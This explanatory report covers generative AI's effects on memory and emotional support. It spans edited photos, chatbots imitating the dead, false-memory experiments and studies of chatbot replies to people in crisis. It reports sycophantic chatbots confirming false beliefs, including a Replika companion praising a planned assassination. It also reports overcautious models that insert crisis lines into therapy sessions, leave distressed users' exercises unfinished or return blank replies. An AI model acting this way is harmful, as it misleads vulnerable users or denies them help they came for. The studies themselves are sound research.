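Photographs raise the same problem, but here the user asks for the change and usually still has the original. In *I'm happy even though it's not real*, Wu, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people in Australia, aged 24 to 54, to bring personal photographs from about one, five and ten years before. By typing instructions to an image model, participants could make up to four edits to each picture: one to reflect how they had felt at the time, one to match their memory of the event, one for sharing and one for display. They produced 105 edited photos containing 133 requested changes, then rated each photo from 1 to 5 for how real it looked and how strongly it connected them to the memory, with 3 meaning the same as the original.

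The researchers concluded that participants valued *felt memory*, their subjective experience of the event, over documentary accuracy. One woman remembered a day as unbearably hot, but her photo showed an overcast sky, so she added sunshine. The few weather changes averaged 4.75 for realness, so people found the altered sky more believable than the one in the original photo. Another woman had the model tidy a set of birthday balloons. It misspelled "Birthday", but she still liked the result. Some letters had fallen before the photo was taken, and the edited version looked more like what she saw when she opened the door.

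The study's conclusion is stronger than its counts support. The researchers classed only 10 of the 133 changes as attempts to bring a picture closer to the remembered event. People more often wanted to strengthen a mood (29), make the story clearer to others (25) or adjust someone's appearance (22). Much of this is ordinary retouching, which people did before generative AI and few would call an error.

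Nine of the 12 participants freely extended, tidied or added to backgrounds but treated faces as off limits. Altering a face, one woman said, made it feel like "looking at another person". Changes to the surroundings had an average realness rating of 4.16, compared with 2.80 for changes to faces, with clothing and posture in between. However, participants did ask for 16 changes to faces, and two people were pleased with the smiles they got. Three Asian participants disliked the broad, white-toothed smiles the model gave them, and one of them said that it did not feel like his own smile. People might be less strict about faces if the model reproduced their own expressions.

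Participants minded when the model removed facts they had not chosen to lose. One woman used it to remove a crowd from the background of a picture, but it also removed the pier by which she recognized the location. For a moment she could not tell which of two places the picture showed.

### If users do not mind factual errors

The argument for not requiring factual accuracy starts from respect for users. Most of Manning's participants found the conversations moving, and few complained about the facts. Hatherley and colleagues compare deadbots to theatre, where nobody demands perfect fidelity from actors who play the dead. They consider it infantilising to assume that grieving people can't tell fiction from reality.

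Grief therapy already uses invented conversations. In the empty chair exercise, a patient speaks to the dead person as if they were in the room and then answers for them. Studies have found that this can reduce the symptoms of complicated grief, although nobody checks the answers for accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues would let a therapeutic deadbot deliberately depart from the truth, for example by leaving out an abusive parent's hostile language so that the patient can work towards forgiveness.

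These are good arguments for invention that the person knows about. The patient in the exercise makes up both sides of the conversation, and the woman who added the sunshine knew that she had added it. A deadbot's user doesn't know which sentences have a basis in the dead person's letters. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge part of this difference, noting that the model's replies do not come from the patient's own memory and so may help or destabilise in ways nobody planned. They also limit their case to private sessions under a therapist's supervision and say that today's systems are not ready even for that, so their argument gives little support to an app that anyone can download.

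Morris and Brubaker also expect people to ask generative ghosts for practical information, which a theatre audience wouldn't ask of an actor playing a grandfather. The possible benefits they list are help with funeral planning, finding passwords and valuables, and learning to cook a favourite dish or repair the kitchen tap, all of which depend on correct answers.

One user cannot waive accuracy on behalf of everyone else. If a bot invents a racist remark and attributes it to a grandfather, it damages his name among relatives who never opened the app. Living relatives certainly have an interest in his faithful portrayal. Hatherley and colleagues accept that the dead may have one too, though philosophers dispute whether the dead have interests at all.

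The strongest reason for keeping the requirement is that users may lose very little by it. Many of the lines that people treasured contained no biographical facts. One of Manning's participants was struck by the question "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?", which a model can generate without inventing anything about the dead. In Li and Lan's study, a simulated grandmother told her granddaughter that it wished to hug her, then apologised that it could only do so "in emptiness". The reply was accurate about what the software could do, and it moved her deeply. One harder case is a passage that another of Manning's participants liked, in which her grandmother spoke "with a slight shake of the head". The model probably made up the gesture, although the passage did say that she "might have" spoken that way.

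Developers of bots that imitate the dead still have a duty of factual accuracy, but a narrower one than for an encyclopedia. Affection and small talk don't need support from the source material, and users can knowingly rewrite whatever they choose. But the bot should not add a new claim about what the dead person did, wanted or felt about somebody unless the material supports it. If a daughter asks whether her father approved of her marriage and his letters never mention it, the bot could reply, in his manner, that she was at the wedding and would know better than he does.

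Some users will find that answer disappointing, and nobody has measured how many. Developers can't find out from satisfaction ratings alone, which would reflect the use of "champ" but not the fact that the letter was never written. A modest extension of Manning's experiment would be enough. Each participant would use one version that may invent biographical details and one that may not, and a sibling would check both transcripts.

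## How invented details enter people's memories

If a simulated mother describes a picnic that never took place, her son may object at once or forget it by morning. He may also come to remember the picnic as real and tell his own children about it ten years later. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how such false memories form, mostly out of concern about eyewitness testimony.

### From a plausible detail to a memory

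The son first comes across a detail that fits what he already knows, since his mother did like eating outdoors. To understand the sentence, he has to picture the picnic. Over the following weeks he keeps the image but forgets where he got it, because people often forget the source of information sooner than the information itself. When something later reminds him of the picnic, he has to work out whether he lived through it, heard about it or imagined it.

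The psychologist Marcia Johnson called this last step source monitoring. In her account, memories carry no label of their origin, so people infer it from how a memory feels. An image with colours, sounds and a definite place feels like experience. A daydream usually feels vaguer, and the dreamer may remember the effort of making it up. These cues work badly for generated scenes, because the model supplies the weather, the clothes and the exact words, and the user has no memory of inventing them.

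In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed that changing the verb in a question can make people more likely to remember something they never saw. They played students a film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" or "smashed into" each other. A week later, 16 of the 50 students who had heard "smashed" reported seeing broken glass that was not in the film, compared with 7 of the 50 who had heard "hit".

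Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns followed this in 1978 with experiments on 1,242 people, described in SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026). Participants saw slides of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction, and some then received information that described a stop sign as a yield sign, or the reverse. The misleading information distorted memory more when it came just before the memory test than when it came straight after the slides, presumably because people had by then forgotten more of what they saw and had less to check it against. A mourner's childhood memories, which may be forty years old, could be vulnerable to invented details for the same reason.

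People can also come to remember whole events that never happened. In the "lost in the mall" experiment, 25% of participants reported a false childhood memory of getting lost in a shopping centre, and a larger replication found 35%. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2024) cites the original experiment as a forerunner. In another experiment, researchers showed people a fake photograph from their childhood and guided them through imagining the scene. After three interviews, half had a complete or partial memory of it.

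### Edited pictures

Researchers once had to fake such photographs by hand, but a phone can now do it in seconds. Pataranutaporn and colleagues, including Loftus, ran a preregistered experiment on how AI editing affects memory, fixing their plan before they collected data. They showed 200 people 24 images of daily life, news and documentary scenes, then gave them an unrelated filler task.

Four groups of 50 participants then each saw a different version of the images. One group saw the originals again. Another saw versions that AI had edited, for instance by increasing the military presence in a scene or removing visible effects of climate change. A third saw AI-generated videos made from the originals, and the last saw AI-generated videos made from the edited images. The researchers then tested what everyone remembered of the originals.

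People who saw videos made from edited images had 2.05 times as many false memories as the control group and were 1.19 times as confident in them. Edits to people caused the most errors. In the group that saw videos of edited images, 45.3% of reported memories involving such edits were false. Changes to the surroundings produced the largest increase over the control group, 2.2 times. Age had a small but significant effect, but the researchers detected no effect from scepticism or familiarity with AI filters.

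The increase in confidence is small but matters in practice, because people are less likely to check a memory that they feel sure of.

None of the images belonged to the participants, who had first seen them shortly before. Someone looking at an altered picture of her own wedding has many other memories of that day to compare it with, which should protect her. But she also cares about the picture and may look at it many times. The experiment with fake childhood photographs suggests that personal pictures can mislead people too, although the interviews and imagination exercises probably caused much of the effect.

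Editing your own photographs to match how you remember an event feeling, as Wu and colleagues' participants did, seems harmless while you remember making the change. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe how someone could brighten a picture, forget the edit, and much later mistake the cheerful version for what happened. Some phones also combine the best faces from several shots or remove bystanders automatically, so the owner may never know the picture was edited.

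### Conversations and summaries

A chatbot can mislead people more than a written summary can. In *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), largely the same team had 180 people read articles, including one about Thai politics after the 2023 election. A control group read only the article. The others also read an AI-generated summary or discussed the article with a chatbot, and the AI was either honest or included false information. Misleading summaries increased false memories, and misleading chatbots increased them more, to 2.92 times the control group's level. The team thinks people read a fixed text somewhat critically but stop doing so once they start to talk.

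PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes the experiment as a test of malicious chatbots, which misled people on purpose. Developers don't instruct deadbots to lie about a user's grandmother. But users can't tell whether a falsehood is deliberate, so an accidental one of the same kind should do about as much damage to their memories. The developer's intentions do affect how often falsehoods come up.

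Agreement seems to strengthen the effect. For *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a video of a robbery. Everyone outside the control group then answered questions from a survey, a scripted chatbot or a chatbot built on a language model. Five of the questions were misleading, including one which implied that the robbers had come by car, when they had walked. The researchers had told the language model to agree with participants and reinforce their answers, so if someone accepted that there was a car, it confirmed this and added to the story. People who talked to it formed over three times as many false memories as the control group and 1.7 times as many as those who took the survey. Their number of false memories had not fallen a week later.

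A sycophantic deadbot could do the same to a mourner without any such instruction. If she suggests that her father must have been at the school play, the bot might agree and describe where he sat, and her guess would then look like something he remembered.

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) updated the 1978 experiment in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*. Participants watched a 25-second animation in which a red car approaches a junction with either a stop sign or a yield sign, turns and hits a pedestrian. One to two days later, they read a summary of the clip and answered 12 questions with two options each. Among participants whose summary named the correct sign, 83.6% answered the question about it correctly, compared with 44.8%, which is worse than guessing, among those whose summary named the wrong one. *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that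 it made no difference whether participants believed an AI or a person had written the summary.

The gap of 39 points overstates the damage, because the accurate summary repeated the right answer and so helped its readers. A rough model can separate the help from the harm. Suppose a share f of readers take the sign from whatever summary they get, while the rest rely on their own memory and are right with probability a. Then

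f + (1 − f) × a = 0.836 for accurate summaries

(1 − f) × a = 0.448 for misleading summaries

Subtracting one from the other gives f ≈ 0.39, so about two in five readers adopted the summary's version. That makes a about 0.73, so people would have been about 73% correct if the summary hadn't mentioned the sign. The misleading summary therefore lowered accuracy by roughly 28 points. These figures are approximate because real readers probably reject a wrong summary more often than a right one.

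The result also doesn't show whether the summary replaced the original memory or filled a gap where people had never noticed the sign. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza raised this problem in 1985. They gave misled people a choice between the original item and a new one that nobody had mentioned, and the misled people chose correctly as often as people who had not been misled. In later experiments, misled people did slightly worse. If the original often survives, a sister's correction or an old letter may bring it back, but only if the person had a memory of the event to begin with.

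According to SmarterArticles, the researchers created the misleading summaries by editing AI-written text to name the wrong sign. To study the errors that models make on their own, they separately asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for 20 summaries of the clips. All 20 contained mistakes, 12 added things that were not in the clips, and 19 did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian.

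Summaries of text are much better. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) covers 41,331 summaries of 13,777 news articles. On average, the source article fully supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. Nearly 15%, or more than one sentence in a typical ten-sentence summary, contained something the article neither confirmed nor contradicted.

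A journalling app also works from text, so its error rate is probably closer to the browsers' than to the video summaries'. But unsupported additions may matter more than contradictions when the subject is someone's own past. A user who spent her birthday in York will probably object to an entry that places it in Leeds, but she is less likely to object to an invented detail, such as that she felt distant from her sister that spring.

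### What happens to mourners' memories

The experiments used strangers' photographs and staged crimes. The best evidence about deadbots comes from Li and Lan's 26 interviews. They concluded that conversations with a deadbot first reinforce users' existing memories of the dead person, then idealise the person, and later mix real memories with generated ones.

Seventeen of the 26 users used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, at least some of the time, and half had used their deadbot for six months or less. Much of a bot's information about the dead person came from what the user had chosen to enter, and the bot repeated this material often in conversation. A 19-year-old woman said that when she tried to remember her grandmother alone, many things felt vague, but talking to the bot had "deepened the precious memories between us".

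Rehearsal strengthens memories, but it may weaken the ones it leaves out. In 1994 Michael Anderson, Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork found that practising some items from a category made people worse at recalling the other items in it. Nobody has tested whether this applies to deadbots, but if it does, memories the user never typed in may fade faster than they otherwise would. The woman who said she would gradually forget her father's sternness wanted this to happen, but other users may not realise that what they leave out could affect what they remember.

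Memories start to mix when users bring their present lives into the conversation. A 20-year-old man showed the simulation of his grandfather new photographs of their village and felt that their relationship was continuing as if his grandfather were alive. He was forming true memories of talking to software, but a bot can respond to such material only by saying things the dead person never said.

The woman with the scarf is the clearest case of this mixing. She was 29 and had been talking to a simulation of her maternal grandmother on Doubao for six months. She had entered warm memories of her grandmother, details of her grandmother's illnesses and some regrets from her youth. She also used recordings to recreate her grandmother's voice, and compared the bot to a crutch that could hold her up for a moment.

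One participant showed an AI system an old photograph and heard an account of how she had refused her scarf and wrapped it round her grandmother's neck. She began to wonder whether this had happened. "I feel... it's vague," she told the interviewers.

The story was easy to accept because the photograph was real, the mild scolding suited a grandmother, and nothing the woman knew contradicted it. It also portrayed her as a kind child, so she had a reason to want it to be true.

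When Li and Lan interviewed her, she was still asking where the story came from, so she did not have a false memory. She could develop one later if she forgets that she asked. They interviewed her only once, so nobody knows what she remembers now.

Errors sometimes had the opposite effect, because an illogical answer or a contradicted memory broke the illusion. A 20-year-old man who had simulated a dead friend with ChatGPT was already wary of investing his feelings in the bot, because he feared he would be hurt again if he then discovered it was "just an AI". A mistake helps such a user keep his distance, but it may also lead to the discovery he fears.

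The three-stage account is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is thin. It combines what different people recalled about their own use, and the researchers did not follow anyone from one stage to the next. They recruited participants on social media platforms where people discuss digital mourning. They also had no comparison group, although many people idealise their dead parents without using a chatbot.

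### Ward's argument

In November 2026 the Oxford philosopher Helena Ward published "Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion" in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*. Mnemonic distortion is her term for the harm done when generated misrepresentations of a dead person become part of how people remember them. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) gives a detailed account of the paper, from which the argument can be set out in five steps:

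1. A deadbot produces new content about the dead person whenever someone uses it, whatever the user wanted from it.
2. Some of this content misrepresents the person.
3. Nothing in the chat separates the misrepresentations from the accurate statements.
4. Users are badly placed to tell them apart unaided. They overestimate how accurate language models are, they credit a source that responds to them with more ability than a static one, and grief can impair their thinking.
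5. Some misrepresentations therefore enter users' picture of the dead person, and part of that picture now comes from the software.

Ward uses the term "boundary conflation" for the lack of separation between what a person said, what a model extrapolates and what it invents. Suppose a daughter asks her simulated father about the house where he grew up. His first sentence may repeat an email he wrote, his second may extend an opinion he held on something else, and his third may have no basis at all. The model produces all three by choosing likely words, and they appear in the same window, in his manner and apparently from him. A living father who was unsure might hesitate or say he thought the door was green, but a model can be equally fluent whether or not it has any basis for its answer.

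The accurate sentences also make the invented ones more believable. Ward compares this to reading a biography, presented as factual, of an author you know well. Because the familiar parts are right, you accept the new parts and cannot tell that some are made up.

A more accurate deadbot could leave its users with more false beliefs if its inventions are harder to notice. In a hypothetical example, 10% of a bot's statements about the past are invented and its user notices half of them, so 5 in every 100 statements mislead her. An improved version invents only 6%, but it contradicts itself less and sounds more like her father, so she notices only one invention in ten and 5.4 in every 100 statements mislead her. Developers should therefore measure the inventions that users miss as well as the total.

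The first four steps are fairly well supported. A system that only quotes, such as Kurzweil's Fredbot, avoids the first, but most deadbots generate their replies. Nolan's bot and its imaginary camping trip are an example of the second. The third is how an ordinary chat window works. Sim and colleagues found that people did no better when they knew an AI had written the summary, which is good evidence for the fourth, although Li and Lan's interviewees did catch some errors. The fifth has the least support, because experiments show that false details can enter memories of films and pictures, but nobody has shown how often this happens with memories of a parent.

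Ward says that the risk of memory distortion depends on how developers design these systems, and that distortion will not always occur.

Mnemonic distortion is also broader than false memory. A man who becomes convinced that his father would have despised his new job has no false memory, but his picture of his father has changed. Ward describes the harm as epistemic, meaning that it damages what someone knows. It becomes psychological harm if the man's relationship with his father's memory suffers or he thinks less of himself. The scarf story might never cause psychological harm, but the woman would remember her grandmother less accurately. People will disagree about how much that matters when the story is kind.

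### If memory is unreliable anyway

Ward accepts that memory is reconstructive, and that imagining a dead parent's reaction can change how someone remembers them. Her critics could add that memory gets details wrong but still preserves what matters. Neisser's *John Dean's Memory* (1981) compares what Dean, President Nixon's former counsel, told the Senate's Watergate committee with tape recordings of the conversations he described. Dean remembered his own role as more central than it was, and he often got even the gist of a conversation wrong unless he had rehearsed it or it had come up repeatedly. Yet he was basically right about the larger pattern of events.

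One could defend the scarf in the same way. If the grandmother fussed over scarves every winter, the story fits her character even if that particular incident never happened.

This works when the invented detail expresses something the user already knows. Dean was right about the pattern because he had lived through it, and even his mistaken details came from that experience. A model, however, fills gaps from text about other people's grandmothers. Over hundreds of conversations, its additions would probably make the woman a user remembers more like a typical grandmother, much as Bartlett's readers remembered canoes as boats. A user whose grandmother hated fuss could gradually come to remember her with a scarf, a warm kitchen and a favourite saying.

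Families also embellish, and a single falsehood from a machine may be no worse for memory than one from a relative. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite an experiment in which a social robot gave people wrong information before a memory test and influenced them about as much as a human did. In Sim and colleagues' experiment, people were equally vulnerable whether they thought a person or an AI had written the summary.

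When an uncle tells a false story at a wedding, an aunt can interrupt to say that it was raining and he wasn't there. His nephew also remembers it as one of the uncle's stories. A deadbot speaks in private, in the voice of the person who would know best, and it's available every night. If it invents one detail a week and one in twenty sticks, its user picks up two or three false details a year. Few uncles have that much effect, though a domineering parent who controls the family's version of events might do far worse.

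Some users say that they want closeness from a deadbot and don't care about information. Ward replies that they get information anyway. If a man asks his simulated father about today's news, he comes away with a belief about what his father would have thought. A photograph can't give him one, because it makes no new claims. (An animated photograph does add something, if only a smile.)

Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger reported in 2003 that people who had read short stories containing false facts later gave some of those falsehoods as answers on a general knowledge test, even though they had no reason to study the stories for facts. Treating a deadbot as make-believe may therefore protect a user during the conversation without preventing him from later remembering its false details as true.

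But many of the lines that mourners treasured made no claim about the dead person, and Ward's answer does not apply to those lines. A preference for closeness is therefore a reason to build bots that use only lines of this kind.

### What nobody has measured

The longest follow-up in these AI experiments was one week, in the study of witness interviews. It showed that a false detail can persist after the conversation, but it provides little evidence about what people would remember after ten years. A false memory might fade along with the true ones, or retelling might strengthen it until it becomes a family story. None of the experiments concerned a dead relative or the participants' own lives.

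The effect on people's memories of their own lives is the largest gap, because far more people may rely on tools that summarise their journals or remember their conversations than will ever use a deadbot. Memories of facts, such as where someone worked or whom they married, seem well protected because friends and documents can correct them. Memories of feelings and motives are much easier to distort. If an app's monthly summaries describe a person for years as anxious and avoiding conflict, no document can settle whether the summaries were right, and the person may start to remember those years as anxious ones.

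Researchers have not compared the harms to memory with the benefits either. Accurate reminders may preserve memories that would otherwise disappear, as the 19-year-old woman believed they had for her. Pataranutaporn and colleagues also suggest that edited images might one day help people reframe traumatic experiences. Whether a tool improves or damages memory overall would depend on how many true details it preserves for each false one it introduces, and nobody has estimated that ratio.

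Researchers could study whether deadbots give mourners false memories without deliberately planting any, which would be wrong. They could ask people who are about to start using a deadbot to write down what they remember about the dead person, and ask again after one year and after five. With permission, they could search the chat logs for any new detail in the later accounts and see whether the user or the bot mentioned it first. A group of similar mourners without a deadbot would show how much memories change on their own. The same method would work for journalling apps, where the original entries could also show which version was right.

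## Errors in emotional support: missed danger, empty agreement and misplaced caution

A chatbot can harm a person in distress without making anything up, if its reply doesn't fit their situation. Suppose a man whose wife died a month ago types that he just wants to be with her. Many widowed people who say this mean that they miss their spouse, but a few are thinking of suicide. The chatbot might miss suicidal thoughts, see them where there are none, or judge him correctly and still answer badly.

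| Error | Meaning | What it could look like here |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | Failing to recognise a person in danger | He is thinking of suicide, and it suggests making a photo album |
| False alarm | Treating as in danger a person who is not | He only misses her, and it tells him to call the emergency services |
| Harmful agreement | Confirming a false belief that the person brings | It agrees that her death was his fault |
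| Mistimed advice | Advice that would suit an earlier or later stage | He is panicking, and it recommends a course for widowers |
| Omission | Leaving out support that the situation calls for | It is kind, but never asks whether anyone can be with him tonight |

If a developer makes a chatbot quicker to mention crisis lines without making it better at recognizing danger, it will miss fewer people in danger but alarm more people who are only sad. Better recognition can reduce both errors. Missing someone in danger can lead to a death, but false alarms can also do harm. A mourner who gets a hotline number in reply to an ordinary sad sentence may decide that she can't talk to the chatbot about her grief, and say nothing on the night when she is in danger.

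### Harmless replies that do not help

Tests of how models handle suicide and self-harm have mostly checked whether the models refuse harmful requests. These tests can catch a model that helps someone hurt themselves, but a person who says they no longer want to live has usually not asked for anything the model should refuse.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI, tests how models respond in conversations about suicide, self-harm and related crises. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 such conversations. For each one, a clinician listed what a good reply should do, starting from a model's draft but rewording most of it. These lists contain 6,901 criteria, each weighted from 1 to 20 by its importance in that conversation. A model's score is the share of the total weight that its replies earn. Three language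 models decided by majority vote whether a reply met each criterion, and they agreed with individual clinicians more closely than the clinicians agreed with one another.

The median of the 25 models tested scored 71.4% and the best scored 88.4%. The results varied widely between the seven kinds of criteria.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model on this point |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
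| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Respond with compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Point to practical resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

Models were best at avoiding harmful or lecturing replies and worse at actively helping. A reply such as "I'm so sorry, that sounds unbearably hard" is harmless and doesn't lecture, but it does little to make the person safer over the next hour, because the model hasn't calmed them, found out whether they are alone or brought in anyone else.

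Even when models met every criterion for recognising a crisis, their replies missed at least one of the clinicians' resource steps 35.3% of the time. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that the models named a crisis line or emergency service in 77% and offered no route to human help in 5.5%, so the usual fault was incomplete or generic guidance.

The weakest model, Llama 4 Maverick, met only 20.2% of the recognition criteria, so it often missed the crisis altogether. Another model returned a blank reply in 7.5% of conversations, and a test that rewards refusal would count every one as a pass. It did so in 34.2% of conversations where a user's agitation was escalating but in only 0.8% of those where a user was planning suicide, so its filter was apparently reacting to the wrong signal.

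The models may also differ from clinicians on what makes a good reply. Rein and colleagues showed 22 of them pairs of replies, one of which met a criterion the model had failed, and asked which was better to send. The models mostly didn't choose the reply that met the criterion, although they could usually identify it when shown the criterion. When the criterion concerned practical resources, they explicitly defended leaving these out in 39.4% of their explanations. The researchers leave open whether the models or the clinicians are right.

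The scoring favours long replies because they have more chances to meet a criterion. The top model's typical reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the models generally, and the model fell from first to seventh when the researchers adjusted for length. Someone in acute distress may not read a reply that long. The test also includes no conversations with people who are merely sad, so it can't measure how often a model raises a false alarm.

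### Caution in the wrong place

Prolonged exposure is an established treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. People with the disorder tend to avoid reminders of what happened to them, which brings relief but keeps the memory frightening. The therapist first explains the method. The patient then repeatedly recounts the event in detail, while the therapist says little and occasionally asks the patient to rate their distress. Afterwards they discuss what came up.

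By staying with a painful memory, the patient learns that it is bearable and that the distress passes without anyone stepping in. If the therapist breaks off to soothe them, the patient comes to believe that the memory was too dangerous to stay with. Therapists use a related exercise for prolonged grief, in which the bereaved person retells the story of the death.

In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) asked four models to play the therapist at 250 points in synthetic exposure sessions. Three language models from different companies judged the replies.

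| Model | Cases of inserted crisis resources | Cases of interrupting to calm the patient | Replies containing "you are safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 139 | 139 | 41.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 83 | 162 | 36.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50 | 173 | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | not reported | 34.4% |

The cases appear to be flags from individual judges, so one reply can count as up to three cases. In one session, a patient remembers sitting frozen in a car after a crash. A reference reply that follows the treatment asks how distressed the patient is. Qwen's reply said that the patient was safe in the room and suggested a slow breath. In 49 cases, Gemini's replies treated a memory as a current emergency. One told a patient recalling a hostage situation to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene.

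These replies would do well on an ordinary safety test. The gap between 139 cases and 2 suggests that developers can avoid inserting crisis lines where they don't belong, although about a third of the time Sonnet also told patients that they were safe. The paper's title names safety training as the cause, but Suhas and colleagues compared four finished models. To isolate the cause, they would have needed to compare the same model before and after that training.

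A second test used cognitive restructuring, an exercise from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) in which the therapist helps a client challenge an unhelpful thought and find a more balanced one. All four models did well on 146 ordinary exercises. The researchers then added signs of serious distress, such as thoughts of self-harm, to 29 exercises. GPT-OSS-20B left 29% of these unfinished, compared with 8% of the ordinary ones. Sonnet finished nearly all of them, but judges flagged 31% of its replies for an added safety message, typically a check-in at the end. Suhas and colleagues count these messages as interference. But a human therapist would be expected to ask about thoughts of self-harm that a client mentioned in passing, so some of these check-ins look like good practice.

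No clinicians rated the replies, and the judges often disagreed. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 396 replies that GPT-5.4 approved, apparently because GPT-5.4 overlooked the therapy session, as some of the tested models had, and rated the replies as if they belonged to an ordinary supportive chat.

DistressBench gives a model points for naming a crisis line, but the same response loses points here. Whether a model should name one depends on facts that may not appear in the message, above all whether a therapist is in charge, so a general chatbot often can't tell. If someone alone at home at two in the morning starts typing out a traumatic memory, it is sensible to try to calm them and offer a way to reach another person, even though the same reply would spoil a therapy session.

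### Advice that comes too early or too late

Timing is hard to study because it requires following people through a crisis and the months after it. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) instead built simulated users from chatbot histories that 22 people had donated. Each simulated user had 60 sessions with an assistant that stored memories of earlier conversations. In most simulations, the user disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe anxiety halfway through. The researchers varied the crisis, the user's tone and other traits to produce 14,256 simulations.

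Researchers judged the assistant with CARE, a framework they developed with three mental health professionals. It places a user in one of four states, from acute crisis to rebuilding a routine, and sorts advice into three kinds: calming the person now, connecting them to continuing support and encouraging long-term care. Advice is premature if it suits a later state than the user's and the user didn't ask for it. It is lagging if the user has already shown readiness for more. For example, urging a widower to plan his year while he is still shaking is premature, and offering him breathing exercises when he asks how to go back to work is lagging.

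After a crisis, 7.4% of the assistant's advice was premature, compared with 2.3% in matched calm stretches of the same conversations. Users who became upset and then withdrew received premature advice more often (18.4%) than those who were steadily recovering (10.1%), although they were the least ready for it. The opposite error, advice that lagged behind what users were ready for, was worst after an anxiety crisis. When the simulated user never returned to the subject, 41.6% of the advice given to users who were ready for more lagged in this way.

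The assistant left out support far more often than it gave bad advice. The clinicians found something unproductive in only 1.8% of sessions. But when the crisis came up only once, support they expected was missing from 82.7% of anxiety cases, 61.4% of self-harm cases and 59.3% of cases of suicidal thoughts. These rates fell to 66.8%, 38.3% and 30.8% when the user brought the crisis up again. Most often, the assistant failed to follow up or help plan the next steps.

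All of the simulations come from 22 histories and one assistant, the open model Gemma 4 31B with a memory system that the researchers built, so the study is less solid than the number of simulations makes it look. Language models also did most of the labelling. It is debatable how much follow-up is desirable. Min and colleagues warn that a person who has chosen not to revisit a crisis may not want an assistant to bring it up. A widow asking for a recipe, for example, might not want to be reminded of the night she broke down.

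### What people at risk say they want

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half had had suicidal thoughts in the past year.

Most participants (71.3%) were in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both, so a lack of professional care does not seem to be the main reason they used chatbots. The most common reason for turning to AI instead of a person was not wanting to burden or worry someone (62.4%). Fewer said that they had nobody they trusted to talk to (40.1%) or that professional help cost too much (30.7%). About one in five feared what might happen if they told a professional. One worried that if they went into hospital, nobody would look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease. For this person, a chatbot that immediately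 passed the conversation to the authorities would create the problem they were trying to avoid.

Nearly three quarters of participants found the conversations helpful often or very often, and 3% found them harmful that often. People with and without recent suicidal thoughts reported similar benefits, but those with such thoughts reported more harm and reliance. The survey asked participants whether a chatbot had ever encouraged or normalised something harmful, discouraged them from talking to others, or reinforced an ungrounded belief. Among participants without active suicidal thoughts, 44.1% reported at least one of these, compared with 66.7% of those with such thoughts and 19 of the 21 people who had been psychiatric inpatients that year. Heavier use did not explain the difference. These answers rely on memory and on each person's idea of what counts as harmful, and people in worse health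 may have had riskier conversations.

Participants also ranked six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. The most popular was to acknowledge the person and then show crisis resources. Opinion was divided on connecting the person to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. The researchers subtracted the average rank of the three replies that offered resources or a handover from that of the three that continued the conversation, so a positive score means a preference for resources or a handover. The score was 1.30 among people with no recent suicidal thoughts, 0.54 among those with recent suicidal thoughts, and 0.07, or almost no preference, among those with two or more signs of high risk.

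This may be because people who have been through a crisis know better what helps, or because the crisis itself makes them avoid help. A developer can't settle which explanation is right by asking users to vote, but the results show that designers who have never been suicidal may overestimate how welcome a handover is.

Chatbots had suggested professional or crisis support to 89.1% of participants, and nearly all of them approved of the suggestion. Yet people who received it more often were no more likely to contact a professional. Suggestions to talk to a friend, relative or peer were associated with twice the odds of contacting a trusted person. This may be partly because chatbots suggest friends to people who have mentioned having some. Still, suggesting personal contacts more often would be easy to test, and for someone afraid of being a burden, help wording a first message to a sister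 may be more useful than another phone number.

### Agreement that feeds a false belief

In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), the philosopher Lucy Osler of the University of Exeter argues that people can be misled by a chatbot's fabrications and can also "hallucinate with" it, when a false belief grows through their conversation. Sometimes the user supplies the falsehood, and the chatbot confirms it and adds to it.

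Osler's main example is Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested in the grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021, where he had come to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In the weeks before, he had told Sarai, a companion on the app Replika, that he was an assassin. The chatbot said it was impressed, called his plan wise and told him he was well trained. Doctors found that he had psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that can include delusions, false beliefs held despite clear evidence against them.

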